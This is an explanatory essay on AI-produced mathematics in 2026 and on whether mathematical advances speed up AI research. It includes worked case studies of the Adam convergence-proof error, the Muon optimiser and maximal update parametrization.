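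Ten more results followed on 1 August, from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. They included better limits on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions and on the size of error-correcting codes. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000 in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, took this to be the cost of each solution and noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had tried and failed to solve.

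The Navier–Stokes result in September was a much larger effort. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can, under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how they did it:

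- On 1 September the researchers set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. Agents could communicate within their group. Some groups received versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that asked for a proof, and others received versions that asked for a disproof.
- Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, and solved it. The researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler solution.
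- After a while the researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. They also switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model when one became available.
- A group of about 10,000 agents found the solution 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a Lean version.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the millions of dollars. The controversy concerns Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had already solved a version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force. OpenAI acknowledged that they had solved that problem first and said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen their work. It couldn't rule out that anonymised data from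 their use of its products had helped improve its models.

This looks more like a research programme than anything the Olympiad model did. The agents did an enormous amount of skilled work, pursuing competing approaches, sharing partial results and building on an easier case. But people kept revising the plan. They chose the problems, decided when to abandon the other problems, and picked the Euler solution to build on. Toner and colleagues list such decisions about where to spend computing power among the main tasks of a research scientist.

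### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published further results from the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. It released 722 papers, sorted into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Each group deals with one open problem, and reports of the number of results differ because some counted papers and others counted problems. Deutscher's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math discoveries in major scientific milestone* (2026) counts each paper as a discovery in its headline, which makes the number of discoveries look almost twice as large as it is.

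According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 problems (about 234) as fully solved and reported special cases of another 27 per cent (about 100). Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research mathematics.

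This time OpenAI also said that it had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model had results to publish on roughly 9 per cent of them and full solutions to about 6 per cent. That rate is remarkable because people had failed to solve any of these problems. The same rate would be awkward in AI research, where a laboratory might need a training run to discover that each idea had failed.

The results also took little computation. The average one took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that three hours corresponds to between 1 and 20 million tokens. The agents on the Navier–Stokes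 problem produced about 130 billion tokens, or some 13 million each if there were 10,000 of them. By these estimates, a typical October result needed about as much computation as one of the September agents used.

The best-known result was an exception to the usual procedure. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, still open at the time, is that all the important zeros lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. No one had previously excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width. According to Leech and colleagues, the result has no practical use.

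More than 80 of the papers are about theoretical computer science, according to Deutscher, and three of these deal with matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks. Despite their apparent relevance to the results route, these three don't make the multiplication in a training run any faster, because they only improve estimates of the theoretical limit on how fast matrices can be multiplied.

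Other companies' general-purpose models have produced similar results. Anthropic's Claude wrote the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) noted in September that Anthropic and Google had also reported advances in AI-driven mathematics.

### Does mathematics make a better AI researcher?

A model that can do all this will probably also be a useful research assistant, but that doesn't show that training on mathematics made it one. Such training might improve the model's research ability, as the skill route requires. Or a general training method might improve mathematical and research ability separately, in which case a laboratory could have produced much the same researcher without training its models on mathematics.

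Pachocki takes the first view. He told the interviewer that there is "a definite transfer from mathematical reasoning to AI research", and pointed out that many of OpenAI's best researchers trained as mathematicians or in other theoretical fields. He gave no measurements, and the comparison with people is weak evidence that models will show the same transfer. Mathematics departments select people who are already good at abstract reasoning, and many of them would presumably have made good AI researchers after a physics degree too. Human mathematicians also have common sense and years of experience with vague requests, which a model has to learn outside mathematics.

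*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* reports a more informative controlled experiment. The researchers trained copies of one language model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone, using different methods. Copies trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some of their ability in other areas, while copies trained by reinforcement learning generally did well in those areas too. Transfer is therefore possible, but it depends heavily on the training method. The model was small by current standards, and the experiment did not test whether the training made it better at AI research. The experiment also had no matching copy trained on another subject, such as programming, so it can't show whether mathematics is an especially good subject for this purpose.

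Litt's view is closer to the idea of a common cause. In his interview with Epoch AI, before the breakthroughs of 2026, he said the main obstacle to automating mathematical research, as with automating anything else, was that models couldn't do long tasks. He expected models to produce good research mathematics at about the time they could do six-month software projects.

He also thought that skill in one area of mathematics did not transfer easily to others. Models of the time knew a great deal of algebraic geometry, but on problems in that field they mostly searched the literature and added a step or two, whereas they made real attempts at problems in combinatorics. He guessed that the easier subjects had more training data. If skill in combinatorics didn't transfer to algebraic geometry, it is hard to see why it would transfer to designing experiments. The October papers weaken this objection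 because they cover about 20 fields, including algebraic geometry, but OpenAI may have trained the model on each of those fields.

### Methods that moved beyond mathematics

The methods route depends on a weaker assumption. It can work even if learning to write proofs doesn't make a model a better researcher, as long as the people who trained the model learned something they can use again.

The best evidence comes from OpenAI's Olympiad team. Earlier reasoning models had trained mostly on problems with a single numerical answer, which a program can easily check. A proof is harder to grade because it is several pages of argument that may be mostly right, or right but badly explained. Sheryl Hsu, a member of the team, told Scientific American that the project had produced general ways to grade outputs that aren't single answers and to keep a model making steady progress on a hard problem for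 a long time. She said the team and others at OpenAI were already applying both beyond mathematics, though not yet in GPT-5.

This is what one would expect from the methods route, and it comes from someone who did the work. A research report is more like a proof than a number, so a way of grading long arguments is well suited to training a research agent. But Hsu did not say which products or projects took up the methods or how much they helped. The team had also set out to use only methods that might work elsewhere, so it may have brought some of them to mathematics from other work. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview with the team, is more useful on how laboratories measure progress.

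Noam Brown, the team's third member, recalled there that as recently as 2024 developers reported their new models' scores on a test of grade-school mathematics. As models mastered each test, developers moved to a harder one, and then to two successively harder American competitions. Pachocki called mathematics OpenAI's "North Star" for reasoning models. For a long time the models couldn't solve some simple problems, so the researchers could see where they fell short and measure whether a change to the training helped.

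A good measure can speed up research by itself, because a laboratory that can tell within a day which of two training methods produces better reasoning will waste less computing power than one that has to guess. But this benefit depends on mathematical scores predicting performance on the tasks the laboratory cares about, and they will probably predict it less well as models become better at mathematics than at most other things. By April 2026 Pachocki was already saying that OpenAI's focus had shifted to how useful its next models would be in the real world.

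Tools have also moved from coding to mathematics. In the Navier–Stokes project, the researchers used Codex, a product developed for programmers, to pool the agents' ideas, which helped to solve the problem. Pachocki named the explosive growth of coding tools, not progress in mathematics, as the biggest change of the preceding months. Mathematics looks like one of two subjects on which OpenAI develops its methods, and the other, coding, is much closer to AI research.

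Publicity is surely another reason. A Millennium Prize problem gets more attention than a better score on a programming test, and the attention has sometimes caused trouble. Bubeck once announced that OpenAI's models had found solutions to ten Erdős problems listed as open. The models had mostly found them in the literature, but many readers thought they were new proofs. The post led to a public row with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's models have since produced more than ten original solutions.

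More recently, an independent group of mathematicians that was advising OpenAI on how to publish its results asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. TechSpot reports that OpenAI refused, saying that such tests help it develop tools for mathematics and other sciences faster. OpenAI might have given the same reason if it wanted only publicity, but it found the May result while evaluating a new model, and it started the September project partly because its latest model had done so well on its benchmarks. Both facts are consistent with OpenAI using hard problems to find out what its models can do.

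On balance, the evidence favours the view that a general method improves mathematics, coding and research together, and that mathematics is a convenient place to develop parts of that method and measure the results. Skills learned in mathematics may well also transfer directly.

### Hilton's forecast

If one general method is behind all this, mathematics and AI research might be automated at about the same time. Jacob Hilton works on AI alignment theory at the research organisation ARC and helped develop the grade-school test that Brown mentioned. In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* (2025), he argued that it was plausible that for several years around 2030 AI would instead be vastly superhuman at mathematics but worse than people at most white-collar jobs.

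His standard for "vastly superhuman" is a system that could return a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours for any problem a human mathematician could solve in ten years. He considered this a serious possibility within four to eight years, for three reasons. Researchers have usually needed little effort to reach superhuman performance once a computer could easily check results, as in board games. Progress in mathematics had been faster than almost anyone forecast. And the only ingredients still missing seemed to be reliable autoformalization and a way to generate varied problems of gradually increasing difficulty.

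Hilton expected other work to take longer because it is harder to check. Nobody can score an AI's management of a small business in a few seconds, and companies might need years to build ways to collect such slow and expensive feedback. He also extrapolated AI companies' revenues and found that, even on OpenAI's own projections extended by four years, they would reach only about 1 per cent of the world economy by 2033.

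Hilton doubted that transfer of skill was a strong reason to work on mathematical AI. He thought today's reasoning models might already show some transfer, but expected it to weaken as systems became superhuman, because they would rely increasingly on specialised intuitions. He added that specialised mathematical ability doesn't seem to transfer far in people, and that machine learning is usually worse at transfer than people are. He gave more weight to "research pay-offs", meaning the general discoveries about machine learning and the prestige that a laboratory gains along the way. These benefits and the tractability of mathematics were probably the main reasons companies had prioritised it. But he thought work on other AI capabilities would bring much the same benefits, so his argument gives the methods route only weak support.

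In the most important reply to the post, a commenter objected that Hilton had set aside any feedback from AI systems speeding up AI research. A system that was superhuman at every task that is quick and easy to check could do much of the coding in AI research, and probably some small experiments whose results carry over to larger models. The commenter thought that fully automating research engineering alone could make AI progress about three times as fast, though this would also require some skill at tasks without formal checks. By the formula for a partial speed-up, the machine must do at least two-thirds of the work to triple the pace. That is far too much for a theorem prover, but not for a system that can also write and test code. The commenter still agreed that superhuman mathematics might come years before the automation of most white-collar work, and agreed more strongly that it would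 come before AI research was fully automated.

In the same exchange, the commenter guessed that developers had trained the Olympiad models using better ways to check informal proofs, without translating them into formal ones. The commenter thought models would also improve quickly at software engineering if these checks worked there. Hilton agreed that formalization hadn't driven the results, but doubted that informal checking would be reliable enough to take models far beyond human ability. Another commenter questioned whether proofs were the main bottleneck even in mathematics, since some mathematicians say deciding what to prove is harder.

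The mathematical half of the forecast has held up very well. In *The future of human mathematics*, written about a year later, Hilton said that he had, if anything, underestimated the pace, and that AI would probably be superhuman at purely formal problems before the end of the decade. As far as anyone can tell, the October model fell short of the full standard, because it did not solve about nine-tenths of its problems, although no one knows how many of those a person could have solved in ten years.

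The other half concerns the years up to 2033, so it is too early to judge. For AI research, however, the expected gap has not simply been mathematics first and everything else later. By April 2026, when its models were only beginning to solve research problems in mathematics, OpenAI was already using Codex for most of its own coding. The gap may instead lie within AI research, between tasks a computer can check, such as making a program run faster, and tasks it can't, such as deciding which question should get the next month of computing time.

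## Adam, an optimiser whose convergence proof was wrong

Choosing an optimiser involves both kinds of task, since a computer can check a proof about the optimiser but not whether the trained models are good. Adam, the standard optimiser for neural networks for most of the past decade, came with a convergence proof that was wrong, and people kept using it anyway. Its history gives some idea of how much an automated proof checker would have helped.

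### Gradient descent and Adam

The earlier single-weight training example used gradient descent, which subtracts the gradient times the learning rate, η, from the weight at each step. A neural network has a gradient for every weight. Calculating them on all the training data at each step would take too long, so programs estimate them from a small batch of examples, which makes the estimates noisy. A single learning rate also suits some weights badly. If one weight has gradients of around 100 and another around 0.01, the program moves the first about 10,000 times as far as the second.

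Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced, deals with both problems by keeping two running averages for each weight. If *g* is the weight's latest gradient, the update is

new *m* = β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*

new *v* = β₂*v* + (1 − β₂)*g*²

new *w* = *w* − η*m̂* / (√*v̂* + ε)

The average of recent gradients, *m*, is called momentum and smooths out noise. With the usual β₁ of 0.9, each step keeps 90 per cent of the old average and adds 10 per cent of the new gradient. The average of recent squared gradients, *v*, measures how large the gradients typically are. Its decay rate, β₂, is usually 0.999, so *v* changes slowly. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam divides them by correction factors that approach 1 during training. The hats mark the corrected values. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero.

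Dividing by √*v̂* cancels the scale of the gradients. If all of a weight's gradients were 100 times as large, *m̂* and √*v̂* would both be 100 times as large and the step would be the same. A weight whose gradients stay about the same moves by about η per step, and one whose gradients keep changing sign hardly moves. This makes a suitable learning rate fairly easy to guess in advance.

### The theorem and its false step

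Kingma and Ba also published a proof that Adam converges. In their setup, an optimiser chooses weights at each step and then incurs an error on the next batch. Its regret is its total error minus that of the best fixed weights, chosen with hindsight. According to their theorem, Adam's average regret per step shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*T* over *T* steps, so in the long run it does as well as the best fixed weights.

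The theorem assumes that the error functions are convex, or bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where an optimiser could get stuck. The error functions of neural networks are not convex. Kingma and Ba acknowledged that their analysis didn't cover such problems and relied on experiments instead. Even a correct proof would therefore not have guaranteed that Adam converges on the networks people wanted to train.

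The proof fails because it assumes that a weight's effective learning rate, η/√*v*, never rises. That is true of plain gradient descent with a shrinking η, and of AdaGrad, an older method that gives all past gradients equal weight. But Adam gives older gradients less and less weight, so *v* can fall after a large gradient, which raises the effective learning rate. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) identified this mistake in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, first presented in 2018, and showed that the theorem itself is false, so the proof cannot be repaired.

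Their counterexample has a single weight, *x*, which must stay between −1 and 1. The errors cycle through 3*x*, −*x* and −*x*, so the gradients cycle through 3, −1 and −1. The errors in each cycle add up to *x*, so the best choice is *x* = −1. Gradient descent moves towards −1, because its three steps of −3η, +η and +η add up to −η in each cycle.

When Adam runs without momentum (β₁ = 0) and with β₂ = 0.1, *v* settles into a repeating pattern after a few cycles. It is about 8.21 after the large gradient, then 0.1 × 8.21 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.72, then 0.1 × 1.72 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.07, and the next large gradient brings it back to 8.21.

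| Gradient | *v* | √*v* | Step, as a multiple of η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.21 | 2.86 | −1.05 |
| −1 | 1.72 | 1.31 | +0.76 |
| −1 | 1.07 | 1.04 | +0.97 |

The steps add up to +0.68η, so the weight drifts to +1, the worst point. Only the large gradient moves the weight in the right direction, and Adam divides it by nearly its own size. At +1 the error is 1 per cycle, compared with −1 at the best point, so the average regret stays at about 2/3 per step however long training lasts.

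A β₂ of 0.1 is far below the recommended 0.999. At 0.999, *v* barely changes within a cycle, the steps are about −1.57, +0.52 and +0.52, and the weight correctly moves left. But Reddi and colleagues proved that for any fixed settings with β₁ below √β₂, which include the usual ones, there is a problem on which Adam fails to converge to the best solution. In one of their experiments, the gradient was 1,010 once every 101 steps and −10 on the others, and Adam with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99 moved the weight to the wrong end of its range.

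Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, extended the result to all fixed settings. They returned to the three-step pattern but made the large gradient only slightly more than 2, by an amount that depends on the settings. Their formulas imply that at β₂ = 0.999, without momentum, the gradient must exceed 2 by less than 0.001. The two ends of the interval are then almost equally good, so Adam loses very little by drifting to the wrong one.

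### Why practice hardly changed

Reddi and colleagues proposed a fix called AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest *v* so far instead of the current *v*. In the example, this keeps the divisor at about 2.86, so the steps become −1.05, +0.35 and +0.35, and the weight goes to −1. AMSGrad did better than Adam in their tests on handwritten digits and small photographs. The paper won a best-paper award at a leading machine-learning conference.

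Adam nevertheless appears to be more widely used than AMSGrad, according to Heilman and Mohanty. They list BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 among the language models trained with Adam or AdamW, a variant that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The 2018 counterexamples apply to the settings used for all four. AMSGrad may also have a practical drawback, because a large gradient permanently limits its step size, so one unusual batch can slow a weight's updates for the rest of training.

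In *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a better explanation for Adam's success. Reddi and colleagues chose the settings first and then constructed a problem on which Adam fails to converge with those settings, whereas practitioners start with a problem and then tune the settings. Zhang and colleagues proved that if the problem is fixed and satisfies fairly mild conditions, unmodified Adam converges whenever β₂ is large enough and β₁ is below √β₂. Their proof does not require convexity, but it guarantees only that Adam converges to or near points where the slope is zero, which need not be the best points. They also proved that Adam can diverge when β₂ is too small.

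In this analysis, the safe threshold for β₂ rises as batches get smaller, so Zhang and colleagues advise people who have trouble with Adam to increase β₂, especially if their batches are small. They tried 2,500 combinations of β₁ and β₂ on each of two image datasets and found low error for nearly every β₁ when β₂ was large, but about 1.4 times as much error in a region where both were small. Studies of language-model training have also reported better results from adjusting β₂ this way. However, Kingma and Ba had recommended a β₂ of 0.999 from the start, based on experiments.

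A proof checker such as Lean would have caught the original mistake at once, because it would have required a proof that the effective learning rate never rises, and no such proof exists. AI systems can now do this kind of checking on published work. *ProofLoom* (Wang, Li and Yuan, 2026) describes a system of agents that translates optimisation papers into Lean, including the convergence proof for AMSGrad. Across 33 algorithms and their proofs, the system found 28 wrong formulas, gaps and mismatches between an algorithm and its analysis.

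One of these errors, which resembles Adam's, concerns sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have low error. The published proof assumes that random changes of a certain size to the weights do not reduce the average error, then applies this assumption to smaller changes, for which it can be false. Wang and colleagues corrected the theorem by stating the assumption for the smaller size, and did not need to change the training method.

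If such a system had existed in 2014, Kingma and Ba would probably have published Adam with the same experiments but a weaker theorem, or none. Researchers might have learned about the danger of a low β₂ a few years earlier and started work sooner on AMSGrad and similar variants. Those variants did not displace Adam, so an earlier start would probably have made little difference to the models people trained.

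### Muon's mathematical origin

Theory had more influence on Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues released in 2024. It was the first optimiser to seriously challenge AdamW for training large language models. Adam treats each weight as a separate number, but most of a language model's weights belong to matrices, grids of numbers that transform the signals passing through a layer. Muon uses this structure.

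Any matrix *M* equals *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where *V*ᵀ rotates the input, Σ stretches it along each axis by an amount called a singular value, and *U* rotates the result. Muon averages recent gradients, as Adam does, and arranges the averages in a matrix. It then replaces each of this matrix's singular values with approximately 1, which leaves approximately *UV*ᵀ, and changes the weights by the result times the learning rate. If the singular values were 10 and 0.1, an ordinary gradient step would change the layer 100 times as much in one direction as in the other, whereas Muon would change it about equally in both.

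Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, trace this rule to an older optimiser called Shampoo. Shampoo multiplies the gradient matrix *G* on the left and right by powers of two other matrices, which average *GG*ᵀ and *G*ᵀ*G* over past steps. Two mathematically minded researchers, Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, noticed what happens without the averaging. With *G* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, the left-hand factor (*GG*ᵀ)^(−1/4) is *U*Σ^(−1/2)*U*ᵀ and the right-hand factor is *V*Σ^(−1/2)*V*ᵀ, so the update becomes

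*U*Σ^(−1/2) Σ Σ^(−1/2)*V*ᵀ = *UV*ᵀ

Suppose an update may change a layer's output by at most a fixed multiple of the size of its input. For a small step, subtracting a multiple of the same matrix, *UV*ᵀ, reduces the error faster than any other permitted update.

Calculating *UV*ᵀ exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, which AI chips do quickly. With the coefficients used in *Muon* (2025), a comparison on language models, each round turns a singular value *s* into 3.4445*s* − 4.7750*s*³ + 2.0315*s*⁵. A value of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two. It then moves between about 0.7 and 1.1 instead of settling at 1, because these coefficients trade accuracy for speed. Training evidently tolerates the error.

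### From speed contests to large models

Muon first became known through contests to train a small model to a fixed score as quickly as possible. PyPI's *Muon optimizer* reports that Muon cut the time to reach 94 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one A100 chip. It also improved the speed record for matching the smallest GPT-2 model by a factor of 1.35. Such contests offer some protection against unfair comparisons, because competitors have worked hard to improve the old method before someone tries a new one. But the results provide little evidence about how Muon performs on models thousands of times as large.

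Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, supplied evidence at that scale by training its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the training covered 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in error. PyTorch, the most popular software library for training neural networks, now includes Muon. One of its options, based on Moonshot's version, lets users keep the learning rate they had tuned for AdamW. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), Muon also needs less memory for running averages than Adam, because it stores one per weight instead of two.

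### How much does Muon save?

Estimates of Muon's advantage vary widely. *Muon* found that the optimiser needed 48 to 52 per cent of AdamW's computation to reach the same error, and that its advantage grew slightly with model size. Moonshot's researchers also reported a roughly twofold speed-up. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that the optimiser saved only 10 to 15 per cent of training tokens.

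Poor tuning of AdamW seems to explain many of the larger figures. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) carefully tuned AdamW and ten rivals before comparing them. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, so a new optimiser that was no better than tuned AdamW could appear to double the speed of training if it was compared with the original recipe. Muon was about 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW on models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. If that decline continued, Muon would have almost no advantage over AdamW on the largest models.

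Qiu and colleagues suspected that the decline came from the settings. Researchers usually extrapolate a large model's settings from those of smaller models, and a rule that works for AdamW may be wrong for Muon. Qiu and colleagues worked out separate rules for each optimiser, partly from maximal update parametrization, a theory of how learning rates should change with model size. Muon then stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rules, its advantage quickly disappeared. The team also calculated that a 2 per cent difference in error can correspond to a 40 per cent difference in computation, so small mistakes in tuning can distort these estimates.

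The sequel to Wen and colleagues' paper, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), again measured a gain of about 10 per cent for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. A modified version that holds the magnitude of the weight matrices fixed gained 20 to 30 per cent, and its lead grew with longer training. It also beat AdamW in a single comparison at 8 billion parameters, with settings chosen by hand. The decline in Muon's gain as models grow therefore looks at least partly avoidable, but even 8 billion parameters is far below the size of leading models.

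Most of these figures count tokens or training steps, which leaves out the time Muon's extra calculations take. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested image-generating models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon had the lower error after the same number of steps at every size, but through much of the training AdamW reached a given error in less time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that Muon won all 20 paired comparisons on equal data, while AdamW won on training time for language models. Muon's calculations took more than half the training time in that experiment. Better software should greatly reduce that time, since Wen and colleagues cite evidence that a good implementation can keep the extra computation below 10 per cent.

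A lower error at the end of this initial training may not produce a better finished model. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, compared models after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks. Once the initial training had used enough data, the AdamW models did better than the Muon models, and larger models reached this point with less data per parameter. Li and colleagues discovered this reversal by training and comparing models. They then proved a related result for a much simpler model, and that result may explain the reversal.

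Like Adam, Muon fails on the 2018 counterexample. For a single weight, without momentum, Muon keeps only the sign of each gradient, so gradients of 3, −1 and −1 produce steps of −1, +1 and +1 times the learning rate, and the weight drifts to the wrong end of its range. Heilman and Mohanty proved that Muon with any fixed amount of momentum fails on a similar example. Moonshot has nonetheless used a variant of Muon to train a trillion-parameter model.

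Muon is still better evidence for the results route than Adam's faulty proof, because its update came from a piece of mathematics and people found it worth using. An AI that was very good at mathematics might find many more such updates. Researchers would then have to compare each one with a well-tuned alternative at several model sizes, and two years of such comparisons have not settled how much Muon saves.

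## Maximal update parametrization, a theory that made tuning cheaper

Muon is hard to compare with AdamW partly because an optimiser's best settings change as a model grows. Maximal update parametrization (μP) is a set of rules for adjusting those settings. Researchers derived the rules mathematically before anyone used them to tune large models, which makes μP the best older evidence that theory can speed up AI research.

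### Why small models mislead

Each unit in a layer of a neural network adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a number called its activation. The number of units is the layer's width. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers with widths from 256 to 8,192. The best learning rate shifted by a factor of about ten over this range. At the best rate for the narrowest network, the widest one performed very badly, if it trained at all.

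Tuning a very large model directly takes too much compute, because trying ten learning rates requires ten full training runs. A laboratory can instead find the best rates for several small models, fit a curve to them and extrapolate. But fitting the curve takes many runs, and it may fail for models outside the range of sizes used to fit it. μP changes how the network's initial weights and learning rates depend on width, so that one base learning rate should work at every width.

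Yang and Hu had developed μP a year earlier to answer a theoretical question, and cheaper tuning was a by-product. In an older mathematical description of infinitely wide networks, training hardly changed the internal representations, although real networks do learn new ones. μP gave an infinite-width limit in which the representations change during training.

### The calculation for one hidden layer

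Consider a network with one input *x*, *n* hidden units and one output. Hidden unit *i* multiplies *x* by a weight *U*ᵢ, and the output is the sum of the hidden activations, each multiplied by a weight *V*ᵢ:

*f*(*x*) = (*V*₁*U*₁ + … + *V*ₙ*U*ₙ)*x* = (*V*·*U*)*x*

In the standard method, each *U*ᵢ starts as a random number with a typical size of 1, and each *V*ᵢ with a typical size of 1/√*n*. The products have random signs and largely cancel, so the sum of *n* products is typically only √*n* times the size of one. The output therefore starts with a typical size of √*n* × 1/√*n* = 1 at any width.

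The trouble begins with the first training step. With a learning rate of 1, gradient descent changes *V* to *V* + θ*U* and *U* to *U* + θ*V*, where θ depends on the input and the error but has about the same size at every width. The output becomes

(*V*·*U* + θ*U*·*U* + θ*V*·*V* + θ²*U*·*V*)*x*

*U*·*U* is a sum of *n* squares, which can't cancel, so it is about *n*, and the wider the network, the more its output jumps. Dividing the learning rate by *n* fixes this but nearly stops the first layer from learning, because the *V*·*V* term, which is the effect of training *U*, is now only about θ/*n*.

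No single learning rate suits both layers, so μP multiplies a shared base rate by 1/*n* for *V* and by *n* for *U*. It also starts each *V*ᵢ at a typical size of 1/*n*. The second term is then θ*U*·*U*/*n*, or about θ. In the third term, *V*·*V* is about *n* × 1/*n*² = 1/*n*, which the factor of *n* in the learning rate cancels, leaving about θ. The table shows the change in output per unit of *x*, leaving out the small θ² term.

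| Rules | Training *V*, width 256 | Training *V*, width 8,192 | Training *U*, width 256 | Training *U*, width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, rate 1 | 256θ | 8,192θ | θ | θ |
| Standard, rate 1/*n* | θ | θ | θ/256 | θ/8,192 |
| μP | θ | θ | θ | θ |

Under μP, the hidden activations also change by about the same amount at every width. Each *U*ᵢ starts at about 1 and moves by θ*nV*ᵢ, which is about θ. If a step has the same effect at every width, the learning rate that works best in a narrow network should also work well in a wide one, which is plausible but not proved by this calculation.

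### Carrying a setting from width 256 to width 4,096

The rules for Adam are slightly different, because Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate, η, regardless of the scale of its gradients. A hidden unit in a deeper network adds up *n* inputs. If all *n* weights move by η in directions that push its activation the same way, the activation changes by about *n*η, so the learning rate for hidden layers must be inversely proportional to width. The embedding layer, which turns each word or fragment of text into a list of numbers, only looks up an entry in a table and doesn't sum across the width, so its learning rate can stay the same.

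Suppose a researcher finds that 0.004 is the best learning rate for a language model of width 256 and wants to train one of width 4,096, which is 16 times as wide. μP keeps the learning rate at 0.004 for the embedding layer and divides it by 16, to 0.00025, for the hidden and output layers. It also shrinks the typical size of the initial weights by a factor of 4 (the square root of 16) in the hidden layers and by 16 in the output layer. Using 0.004 everywhere could move the hidden activations 16 times too far at each step, while using 0.00025 everywhere would train the embeddings 16 times too slowly.

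### The 2022 experiments

The best-known test used these same two widths. To find settings for a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, Yang and colleagues ran a random search on a model with 40 million parameters, 168 times smaller, and copied the best settings across. The search used 7 per cent as much compute as training the large model once. The resulting model beat the published GPT-3 of the same size and was comparable to one with twice as many parameters.

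That comparison may overstate what μP contributed, because the models differed in two other ways. The new model used a different form of attention from the original, and the team mistakenly retrained the baseline with the old form. Training with μP also kept breaking down until the team switched to more precise arithmetic, which the baseline didn't use.

The BERT results show more clearly whether settings carry over. The team tried 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million parameters, which took about as much compute as training BERT-large, a 350-million-parameter model, once. With the best combination, BERT-large reached a test error of 1.683, against 1.731 for a well-tuned published recipe. The team also used the same search to tune BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters. When the team copied settings from the small model without μP, training diverged for both larger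 models.

A translation experiment gave direct tuning and μP the same amount of compute, enough to try 5 combinations of settings on the full model with direct tuning or 64 on a model a quarter as wide with μP. Over 25 repetitions, the median translation score was 35.33 with μP and 35.00 with direct tuning. The larger difference was in reliability. In the worst quarter of repetitions, direct tuning scored 33.62 or less, compared with 35.27 or less for μP.

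Laboratories adopted the method, which is the kind of evidence needed to support the results route. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several open language models whose developers used variants of μP. The evidence for commercial models is less direct. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, configuration files suggest that xAI used μP for Grok-2, and the GPT-4 report cites a μP paper co-written by some of OpenAI's staff.

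### Which of the rules matter

Later tests confirmed that settings can carry over between widths but cast doubt on the explanation. In *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained tens of thousands of language models, the largest with 26.8 billion parameters. They compared μP with three other parametrizations, including the standard one, and found that settings carried over in all four if each type of layer had its own rule for the learning rate. For Adam, the best combination outperformed μP and used the standard initial weights, with a learning rate that was constant across widths for the embedding layer and proportional to 1/*n* elsewhere.

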